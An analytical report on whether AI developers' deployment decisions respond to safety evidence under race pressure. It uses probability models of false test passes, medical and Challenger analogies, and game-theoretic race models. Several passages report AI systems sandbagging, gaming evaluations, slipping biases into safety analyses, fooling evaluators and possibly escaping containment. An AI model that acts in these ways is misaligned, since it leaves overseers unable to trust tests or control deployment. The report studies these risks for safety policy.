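# Do AI developers' deployment decisions respond to safety assurance under race pressure?

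## What is false assurance, and when could it make safety research harmful?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems check each new system for dangers before deploying it. They test what it can do, try to work out how it operates internally, and write down why they think it is safe enough. Safety assurance is the evidence or argument from this kind of work that gives a decision-maker confidence to deploy the system. Deployment can mean a public release, a release to selected customers, or use inside the company. Senior people at these companies make most deployment decisions, but a regulator that can block a release is also a decision-maker.

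Some critics think that some safety research may increase risk by giving developers the confidence to release dangerous systems they would otherwise have held back. That can happen only if confidence affects what developers deploy, and it may not. Companies and states are competing to lead in AI, and a developer that fears falling behind may release a system regardless of its test results.

### Where the confidence comes from

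An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators might ask a model to find security holes in software, or watch whether it deceives people when deception would help it finish a task. Developers run their own evaluations, and outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also examine new systems before deployment and publish their findings. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026), a critical essay, describes this work as a go-to project for people who want to prevent human extinction.

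A test in which nothing bad happens is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves a system has a capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to draw it out. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Another project then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5% result had greatly understated what the model could do. A system might also recognise a test and do poorly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

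Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedures a neural network follows from its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If they could do this well, they could check a model for deception without having to trust its behaviour. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) doubts that current methods will become highly reliable for systems far smarter than people, but still wants them as one layer of defence among several. Interpretability also has commercial value. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, and that it is a legal barrier in mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation of each decision. Better interpretability could remove that barrier, but whether this would be good depends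 on whether the explanations are right.

A safety case is a structured argument, based on test results and whatever else the developer knows, that a system is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart find that such cases often assume that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear before the dangerous ones do. Either assumption can be wrong without any visible flaw in the safety case. For instance, if a precursor and the dangerous ability appear together, the developer gets no warning, and a safety case written a month earlier will have looked sound.

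### What makes assurance false

False assurance occurs when evidence makes people more confident in a system's safety than they should be. This can happen without anyone lying. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) retells the story of a robot whose task was to grasp objects. It learned instead to put its manipulator between the object and the camera, and the human evaluators, who saw only the camera's view, thought it was grasping the object.

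An honest error can be harmless, however, if it doesn't change what the company does. Suppose evaluators underestimate a model's hacking ability, but the company would have released the model on the same day, to the same customers and with the same safeguards if they had got it right. The company's leaders are overconfident, but the research has not added to the danger. Guest and colleagues offer Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and took down after online trolls got it to post abuse, as a possible case of decision-makers underestimating misuse. Whether the mistaken confidence did harm depends on whether a better test would have delayed the launch or changed the safeguards.

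Critics use the word "safety-washing", on the model of greenwashing, for work that a developer does more to look safe than to be safe. Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing* (2023) lists a false sense of security among its effects, along with confusion about what matters and people going to work for harmful companies by mistake. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar complaint in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, saying that withholding a model from the public served Anthropic's "safety first" image and kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. Publicity aimed at customers, recruits or newspaper readers differs from false assurance if the company's leaders know how thin the evidence is, as they may, because it then misleads nobody who decides on the release. It becomes false assurance when it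 persuades a regulator to approve a system that the regulator would otherwise have blocked, or when the company's own leaders come to believe it.

### The sign-reversal argument

The case that false assurance can make safety research harmful on balance has four premises:

1. Safety research raises decision-makers' confidence in a system.
2. Some of that confidence is undeserved.
3. Higher confidence leads to deployment that would otherwise not have happened.
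4. The harm from the added deployment exceeds the benefit of the research.

If all four premises are true of a piece of research, its net effect changes from good to bad. The argument applies to individual projects, so it gives no reason to think that safety research as a whole is harmful unless the premises hold for most of it.

Guest and colleagues call this worry the "false sense of security problem" in their paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They focus on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Alignment work might make a system look aligned when it isn't, and decision-makers would then deploy a system they would have kept back had they known more. This is nearly identical to premise 3. Alignment work might also make today's systems behave well with techniques that will fail on stronger ones, leading society to think that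 the risks will stay low. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which could probably have used existing techniques to make its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, less blatantly misaligned in early 2023. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not, because the episode made many people aware of the problem and did little damage. They also warn that safety-washing would make it harder for anyone to judge the risks accurately. But they do not accept premise 4 as a general rule. They expect that measures such as outside audits, and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release, can make alignment work highly beneficial.

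Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is more hostile to interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). In a section headed "Interpretability May Be Overall Harmful", Segerie complains of a false sense of understanding, because it is too easy to study a network's mechanisms for a few hours and feel that guarantees are on the way. Segerie notes that most pixel-attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that a network supposedly relied on, proved misleading when other researchers ran basic checks on them. Segerie also suspects that some safety research exists to make the big labs' work on more powerful systems look legitimate. Most of the essay, though, is about better uses of researchers' time, and Segerie grants that some people should keep doing interpretability.

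More sources of error have since become possible, because the system under test may contribute to the mistake. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that models may learn to game evaluations, leading developers to wrongly judge them safe. Many safety researchers also now use AI systems as assistants, and *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes a model that slips small biases into the data analysis. It says the resulting flawed evaluations "could justify deployment of genuinely dangerous systems". Laboratories can study how the models behave, but whether a flawed evaluation leads to deployment depends on what people do with the results.

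In the version most debated lately, false assurance can arise without any test giving a wrong result. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to allow deployment while such a problem is unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or sit in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy without solving them. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment. Even if the solution works, leaders are falsely assured when they infer that a system with no visible problems has none. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making illegible problems legible is almost as good as solving them.

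One reply under the post objects that the argument has the form "if we make things better, people will respond badly, so we should not make things better", and that arguments of this form deserve suspicion. Dai answers that the case against building more capable AI has the same form, since a capable system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. This answer is fair up to a point, and it shows how much Dai's argument depends on people responding in a particular way.

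Some related arguments reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk four feet up. The chalk would let the climber get higher before falling, so it is kinder to refuse. Safety measures that only postpone an AI system's first serious failure would likewise let it happen when the system is more powerful. This argument doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief, but it assumes that the failure will happen. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) compares the whole field to a thermostat because alarming incidents make companies and governments more careful. Work that prevents small incidents would therefore also reduce the pressure to be careful, and may turn out useless or slightly harmful. In *Why impartial altruists should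 suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) mentions complacency at AI companies as one way safety work might raise the risk of an AI takeover, but argues that nobody can put a single credible number on such effects.

### Why everything hangs on deployment

Three of the premises are fairly easy to grant, at least for some research. Premise 1 holds because a clean evaluation is more reassuring than no evaluation. The CyberSecEval episode and the robot's camera trick support premise 2, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing of the present kind cannot fix the underlying weakness. Premise 4 compares the size of the harm with the size of the benefit, and the benefit can be small. If a company would have paid for the same safety work for commercial reasons, which the thermostat essay supposes is common, an outsider who does it adds little, and a modest harm could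 outweigh that benefit. But without premise 3, the research causes no added deployment and so no added harm through this route, and any benefit at all is enough for it to do more good than harm.

Premise 3 is also the only one that technical work cannot settle, because it is a claim about what a company would have done if the evidence had been different. The amount of harm depends on how often a test passes dangerous systems and how often leaders would have released those systems without the test.

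Guest and colleagues point out that even a purely selfish developer would hold back a system that was very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the developer would suffer too. If the system becomes somewhat safer, releasing it becomes worthwhile for the developer, while the remaining risk still falls heavily on everyone else. They call this the "dangerous valley problem". It is a case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. It differs from false assurance because the developer's confidence is accurate, but both occur only if the developer's decision to release depends on how safe the system seems.

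The opposing view is that labs need no such permission and would keep racing with or without alignment research to point to, because money, national security and a general taste for building things already justify the race to the people running it. On this view, race pressure, meaning what a developer expects to lose by acting later than a rival, determines their decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes competition among the risks it asked about and defines it as a race for strategic or economic advantage that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. That definition is compatible with both views, since a developer in a hurry may release too early on average and still stop for a result that is frightening enough.

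Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders would stop even then. One called the idea that they would stop "the halt assumption", and observed that unsolved alignment problems are in plain view today, yet nobody important is moving to halt development. The same person recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another wrote that people with the right incentives can be amazingly good at failing to notice obvious problems. The Grok example is weak evidence that leaders wouldn't stop, because an offensive chatbot is embarrassing but far from evidence of catastrophic danger, and the Pentagon was acting as a customer, not a developer.

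If the sceptics are right that safety assurance doesn't change deployment decisions, then false assurance has no effect, because the people it misleads would have made the same decisions anyway. But defending safety research this way may concede too much. It implies that alarming results can't prevent a release either, so the warnings evaluators hope to provide would also be useless. A critic can go further and argue that a developer who is indifferent to evidence of danger will also be indifferent to methods for removing it. On this view, if deployment will go ahead regardless, neither false assurance nor genuine work on reducing risk makes any difference.

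Whether the claim is true depends on how research affects risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates risk assessment, which informs decisions about development and deployment, from methods for building trustworthy systems and tools for controlling them once they are in use. Assessment affects risk through an information channel, by changing what decision-makers believe and then do. Research can also work through a direct channel, by making the deployed system itself less dangerous. The claim that neither has any effect is true only if a fixed decision to deploy blocks both channels.

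## What would it mean for a deployment decision to respond to safety evidence?

A deployment decision responds to safety evidence if different evidence would have changed the decision. But people who disagree about false assurance often have different comparisons in mind. Someone who says that a clean test result led to a release may mean that the company would have held the model back after a bad result, or that it would have held the model back if nobody had run the test. Either can be true without the other, and whether a flawed test raises or lowers the risk depends on which of them are true.

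### The effect of a single test

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the procedure that developers' safety plans follow for an existing system. Evaluators list ways the system could cause harm, design stand-in tasks that require similar abilities, and try to get the system to do them. If it can, the developer should act, for instance by not releasing it until the risk is addressed. If it can't, the developer assumes it is safe to deploy.

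A simple model of this procedure uses five probabilities. A new system is dangerous with probability p, and a dangerous system causes a catastrophe if the developer deploys it and no harm if the developer withholds it. The test passes a dangerous system with probability a, the false pass rate, and otherwise fails it. The developer deploys with probability d0 if nobody runs the test, dP after a pass and dF after a fail.

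Without the test, a catastrophe requires a dangerous system and a decision to deploy it, so its probability is p·d0. With the test there are two routes to the same end. A dangerous system can pass and go into use, with probability p·a·dP, or it can fail and go into use anyway, with probability p·(1 − a)·dF. Adding the two routes and subtracting the probability without the test gives the difference that the test makes:

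Change in the probability of catastrophe = p[a·dP + (1 − a)·dF − d0]

A negative number means that the test has made a catastrophe less likely.

A perfect test would fail every dangerous system. With a = 0 the only remaining route is deployment after a fail, which has probability p·dF. The imperfect test leaves a probability of p·a·dP + p·(1 − a)·dF, and subtracting p·dF from that gives the cost of its mistakes:

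Cost of false passes = p·a·(dP − dF)

As long as some systems are dangerous and the test misses some of them, this cost is zero exactly when dP = dF, meaning that the developer is as likely to deploy after a fail as after a pass. That is the precise form of the sceptics' reply that false assurance is harmless because companies ignore assurance. (The comparison assumes that the developer would treat both tests alike. A company that knew its test was perfect might obey it more often, and then perfecting the test would help by more than this.)

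The gap between dP and dF measures how responsive the developer is. The default, d0, can change the sign of the first formula but does not appear in the second.

### Four developers

In this example, p = 0.10 and a = 0.4, so one system in ten is dangerous and the test misses four in ten of the dangerous systems. The developers below have the same systems and the same test, and differ only in what they do with the result.

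| Developer | d0 | dP | dF | Change in probability of catastrophe | Cost of false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys regardless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploys by default, stops for half of fails | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Holds unless the test passes | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.004 | 0.024 |

For the developer that deploys regardless, the change is 0.10 × (0.4 + 0.6 − 1), which is zero. Nobody there acts on the test, so neither its errors nor its warnings have any effect.

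For the developer that deploys by default, testing changes the risk by 0.10 × (0.4 + 0.3 − 1), or −0.03. Its test is as unreliable as everyone else's, and false passes leave its risk 0.02 higher than a perfect test would. Testing still reduces the risk because a fail sometimes stops the developer from deploying. A pass doesn't increase the risk, since the developer would have deployed anyway.

The test has the opposite effect when the developer would hold the system back unless it passes. A fail cannot help, because the developer was not going to deploy the system anyway, and every false pass leads to the release of a dangerous system. The test therefore raises the probability of releasing a dangerous system by 0.10 × 0.4, or 0.04. Critics who worry about false assurance usually have this kind of developer in mind, whether or not they say so.

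For the mixed developer, the test raises the risk slightly, by 0.10 × (0.36 + 0.18 − 0.5) = 0.004. A somewhat better test would lower it, because the break-even false pass rate, where 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.5, is a = 1/3. In general, if deployment is more likely after a pass than after a fail, the break-even rate is (d0 − dF)/(dP − dF). This equals 1 for the developer that deploys by default, so no test can raise the risk. It equals 0 for the developer that holds by default, so any test that ever misses a dangerous system adds some risk. Responsiveness limits the size of the effect, and whether the test raises or lowers the risk depends on the default and the false pass rate.

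The hasty developer is still the most dangerous. With the test in place, the probability of catastrophe is 0.10 for the developer that deploys regardless, 0.07 for the one that deploys by default and 0.04 for the one that holds. The test increases risk most at the most careful company because that company's risk was lowest without it.

Safety-washing can do harm even when test results don't affect the decision to deploy (dP = dF). Suppose a company releases a system only after it has been tested, but ignores the result, perhaps because its customers only want to hear that testing took place. Then d0 = 0 and dP = dF = 1. False passes add no risk here, since a perfect test would have had the same effect. But the existence of the test raises the probability of catastrophe by the full 0.10, more than for any developer in the table.

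However, a default of zero is hard to believe as a permanent policy. A company that lacks one test will usually run others, or wait a while and then deploy anyway. If we are asking whether a research project does harm, d0 should represent what the company would do with its other evidence, which may be close to what it does with the new test included. Someone who claims that interpretability research led to a release has to say what the company would have decided from its other tests.

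### Where the default comes from

Doctors have studied a similar problem for longer. Like many medical papers, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* uses a threshold model from 1975 by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It explains that treating and not treating seem equally good to a doctor at some probability of disease, called the treatment threshold, and that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates this with two patients in Uganda and a rapid test for tuberculosis. For one patient, a negative result brings the probability of disease below the threshold, and the doctor withholds the drugs. The other was so likely to have the disease before the test that the probability stays above the threshold even after a negative result, so the doctor may as well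 skip the test and start treatment.

A developer can reason in the same way, releasing a system only if the probability that it is dangerous is no higher than some limit. To work out how a test changes that probability, we also need the test's false alarm rate, which is how often it fails a safe system. Suppose this is 10%. Out of 100 systems, 10 are dangerous and 4 of those pass, while 90 are safe and 81 of those pass. A system that passes is therefore dangerous with probability 4/85, or about 5%, and one that fails is dangerous with probability 6/15, or 40%.

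A developer that tolerates a 50% risk of catastrophe releases whatever the test result. At a tolerance of 20%, it would release without a test but not after a failed one, so the test lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.06. At 7%, it releases only after a pass, so the test raises that probability by 0.04. At 2%, it doesn't release even after a pass.

Race pressure raises this tolerance because developers lose more by waiting. As the pressure grows, the same test at first has no effect on risk, then adds to it, then reduces it, and finally has no effect again. Total risk never falls as pressure increases.

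The developer that tolerates 7% may know exactly how often its test misses dangerous systems and accept the remaining 5% risk. But if a developer that tolerates 2% wrongly believes that the test misses only one dangerous system in ten, it will estimate the risk after a pass at about 1% and release, when the true figure is 5%. Both developers add 0.04 to the probability of catastrophe, but only the second has false assurance. The formula covers only what developers do, so what they believed has to be established separately.

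Defaults also shift, sometimes within an evening. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest temperature for which they had flight experience. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the rocket joints. NASA managers objected strongly, and after about half an hour of private discussion Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, on largely the same data. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time had to prove that it was not. Bob Lund, the vice president who had presented the recommendation to wait, said much the same: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."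 In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, another engineer called it an unachievable burden of proof.

The evidence about the seals was inconclusive, so the shuttle would fly if the default was to launch and stay on the ground if the default was to hold. Much AI safety evidence is also inconclusive, so the choice of default may determine more deployment decisions than the test results do.

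Regulators could prohibit deployment by default until a developer shows that its system is safe. *Shifting the burden of proof* reports that some people think companies should be free to deploy as long as ARC Evals (now METR) could find nothing wrong. It calls this dangerous and prefers something like American drug regulation, in which the company must first show that its product is safe. By the arithmetic above, such a rule would reduce the total risk but make the quality of the tests matter more, because a false pass would become the main way for a dangerous system to be deployed. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal partly addresses this problem. Regulators would halt development if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger, or if a developer could not justify the assumptions behind its evaluation, such as that the evaluators drew out everything the system can do. They think developers cannot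 currently justify many of these assumptions, so under a strict version of the rule, few passes for high-risk systems would count.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is the benefit of releasing safe systems. If only catastrophes count, the best policy is never to deploy anything, and a test that persuades a cautious developer to release can only look bad. With the numbers above, the developer that releases only if the test passes would release nothing without the test, but with it would release 81 safe systems and 4 dangerous ones out of every 100. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm of a catastrophe compares with the benefit of a safe release.

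A method from medical statistics makes the comparison explicit. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as clinically valuable only if using it beats both treating every patient and treating none. For AI, the corresponding policies are releasing everything and releasing nothing. Following the test beats releasing everything if a catastrophe is more than 1.5 times as bad as a safe release is good, and beats releasing nothing if a catastrophe is less than about 20 times as bad. For a system that could kill a great many people, the ratio is surely far above 20, so a test that misses four dangerous systems in ten does not justify a release by a developer that would otherwise hold back.

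The formula also uses a fixed false pass rate, but real systems may affect that rate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models testing as a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI to decide whether to deploy a second copy in the world. In a well-designed evaluation, the AI cannot tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed. If it can tell, the false pass rate may rise as systems become more capable. A break-even rate of one third is of little use if nobody knows whether the true rate is 10% or 90%.

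Finally, p is the same with and without the test, so the sum does not include the direct channel, which is work that makes the system itself less dangerous.

### Ways to respond besides yes and no

The formula treats deployment as a single act, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) rightly lists the variety of release strategies among the things that make these decisions hard. A company that has firmly decided to release a system may still be undecided about when, to whom and with what safeguards, and safety evidence can affect those choices. The formula applies to each of them if "deploy" is defined specifically, for example as a public release on the planned date without extra safeguards.

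Whether to release a model is the most visible decision and perhaps the one that evidence changes least often. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists more ways to respond. Signatories may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must as necessary keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, then add protections and assess the risks again.

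A developer can also respond to safety evidence by delaying a release. A delay reduces risk only if people use the time, for example to test further, fix weaknesses or warn those who would have to deal with the consequences. If the company releases the same system under the same conditions a month later, it has nominally responded to the evidence but done little to reduce the danger.

Who gets a system can matter as much. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public release, which gives a new model to both attackers and defenders, with an early release to defenders only, which leaves attackers one generation behind. It applies the comparison to several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and finds that the gain comes from the defenders' lead over attackers, not from higher capability on both sides. On that analysis, a limited release may be better than either a public release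 or no release, which a formula with a single probability of deployment cannot represent.

A company can also choose safeguards, such as filtering what goes into and comes out of a model, training it to refuse certain requests, or limiting access to vetted users and widening it as experience accumulates. The EU code gives all of these as examples. For models whose weights a company might publish, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists hosted access, selected pre-release and safeguarded weights as alternatives to publishing no weights. Some of these options are easier to reverse than others, since a company can switch off a hosted service but cannot take back downloaded files.

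A developer can also respond to a bad result by retraining the system, but the EU code mentions that training on examples of bad behaviour could make later cases of that behaviour harder to identify. A retrained system that passes the test may be safer, or it may only have become better at passing. Repair also takes staff and time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's AI agents, argues that evaluation is valuable only when a repair depends on it. Over five months, the evaluators produced findings every fortnight, but the firm changed its production system only three times. This suggests a shortage of repair rather than information, although the study concedes that a policy of bundling many changes into each update would produce the same pattern.

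Use inside the company is the easiest of these choices to overlook. A developer can use a system for its own coding and research while headlines describe it as withheld from the public. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create, because someone could steal them or they could escape their containment. The EU code covers use as well as sale, but its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, requires the full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", with lighter evaluations during development. Staff may therefore be working with a new system before the most thorough evidence about it exists.

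Not every evaluation needs to affect a launch. *From More to Better* (2026), on how companies test AI products, gives the example of a debugging task that reveals a weakness in a coding agent. Developers can use the result to fix the weakness, and whether it should block the release depends on how often users would run into it and how serious the consequences would be. Other evaluations act as guardrails, where a rare but damaging failure may be enough to stop a launch even if average quality has improved. A company that releases a product with known flaws may still have acted on its tests, so the relevant evidence is what happened when a product failed a guardrail evaluation.

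### Three tests for reading real cases

Outsiders can't observe d0, dP and dF directly. They usually see a company test a system, announce a good result and release it. Almost any developer would do this, so it doesn't show whether the test result affected the decision. Of the four developers in the table, three always deploy after a pass and the mixed developer does so 90% of the time. After a fail, their deployment rates are 100%, 50%, 0% and 30%. A developer's decision after a fail is therefore more informative than its releases after passes.

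Chinkhumba, Skarbinski and colleagues (2010), in *Comparative field performance and adherence to test results*, studied rapid malaria tests at health centres in Malawi. At centres without a microscope, health workers gave malaria drugs to 98% of patients who tested positive, as their training required, but also to 58% of patients who tested negative, against their training. Looking only at the patients who tested positive would have suggested that staff followed the tests almost perfectly. These health workers had presumed malaria in nearly every patient before testing, so they would probably have treated almost everyone without the test, much like the developer that deploys by default. A negative result stopped them less than half the time. Researchers could measure this because they had hundreds of negative results. Observers of AI companies have far fewer cases and need to examine each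 one more closely.

One test is whether an adverse finding changed the plan, which requires a plan that predates the finding. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra meets that condition. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company had planned an October launch and dropped it after internal tests. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* expressed the belief that external evaluations had never led to a model being blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment. The Astra decision does not contradict that claim, because it rested on internal tests, but it does show that failed tests can change a deployment plan.

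An adverse finding may change a release's safeguards or list of customers without stopping it, so a release after such a finding does not show that the company ignored it. But a response can also be purely nominal, as the Challenger inquiry shows. After damage to a seal in 1985, the manager of the booster project placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six launches in a row, so the constraint had no practical effect.

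The next test is whether the company fixed the date before it had the results. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) holds that evaluations must come early enough to influence decisions, and that the people who decide must see them. If a company has announced a launch, signed up customers and booked the event, and the evaluators report a failure two days beforehand, acting on it would mean undoing those plans. That suggests a high dF but does not prove it, because companies can move dates. NASA called off the Challenger launch planned for 27 January because of high crosswinds, then launched the next day despite the cold. The evidence about the wind reached the people in charge through a routine channel, but the engineers' objection about the seals never did. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.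 A decision can therefore be unresponsive even when the decision-maker is willing to respond, because someone lower down has withheld the evidence.

The last test is whether the same evidence led to different decisions when rivals moved. If a company holds a system back in March and releases it in May, with no new tests or safeguards, and a competitor launched something similar in April, race pressure is the obvious explanation. This test comes closest to an experiment, because the evidence stays constant while the pressure changes. But a company that cared only about safety might also change its mind, because withholding its model prevents less harm once an equally capable one is available elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that a company's release memorandum state what would reopen the decision, such as the appearance of new foreign weights. The way to tell the two explanations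 apart is to check whether the company worked out how much danger its release would add, or argued only that it could not wait.

Companies could make all three tests easier to apply by saying beforehand what they would do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports state which outcomes trigger which action, such as not shipping, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely. The EU code similarly requires a signatory to explain, after the decision, why it judged the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold. With a written trigger, outsiders can compare a stated value of dF with what the company does when a test goes badly.

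## Do race models and experiments predict that competitors ignore risk?

In most formal models of AI races, competitors accept more danger than they would alone, but they do not ignore it. They weigh the danger against losing the race, and slow down if the danger is large enough. In one notable model, even the worst catastrophe deters nobody, but that model depends on strong assumptions. There is less experimental evidence, and it is harder to interpret. People in a simulated race barely reacted to large differences in risk, though they had only a few pounds at stake.

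The models belong to game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Modellers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. The models below assume that players know how dangerous the technology is, so false assurance cannot occur in them as written. But they can show whether competitors who know the danger act on it. If competitors do, mistaken beliefs about the danger should change their behaviour too.

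### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

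A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the runner-up from trying, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With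 the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%.

The danger affects both teams' choices in the model. The leader can take precautions only because the runner-up stops cutting its own once winning would no longer be worth the added risk. But if the teams are level and the enmity is 1, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain. Both teams know this and race anyway, because losing would be as bad for them as disaster.

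Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
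| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, and the teams are safest when they know nothing. A higher µ lowers the risk, because cutting corners then matters less than skill. (When µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, since a team with low capability is then less likely to win.)

Enmity depends partly on how much the winner keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give away part of an enormous profit if it wins. Suppose the pledge covers half the prize, and firms consider those donations 40% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity is then 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, of its original level. In the example with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that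 firms more often have reason to join such a pledge when the race is more dangerous. Danger can therefore also influence competitors through the pledge, but only if firms trust the winner to pay.

### Racing ahead of a safety threshold

Teams in that model choose once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Speed ranges from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, stays the same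 or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that reach the threshold together then advance only as fast as it does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing forever from the threshold:

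- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this, a firm does better by racing even if its rival would have kept an agreement to pace. The upper boundary is the profit growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is above this, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the boundaries, each firm would prefer that both paced, but it can't achieve this by slowing down alone.

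Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard, so the effect of false assurance is my inference from the model, not one of its results. Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and suppose the true effective hazard is 1.2. Firms that know this will not race forever. If safety tests convince both firms that the hazard is 0.8, racing becomes possible. If the tests convince them that it is 0.4, they can no longer sustain permanent pacing, and only racing is left. The technology is as dangerous as before, so the false assurance alone causes the race. An error matters in this model only if it moves the firms' estimate across a boundary. If the true hazard is 0.3 and the firms believe it is 0.1, for example, they race either way.

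Safety research could encourage either pacing or racing. It favours pacing when it makes the threshold rise faster, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up then gives up less growth. It favours racing when it lowers the hazard at a given distance above the threshold, which is a form of risk compensation.

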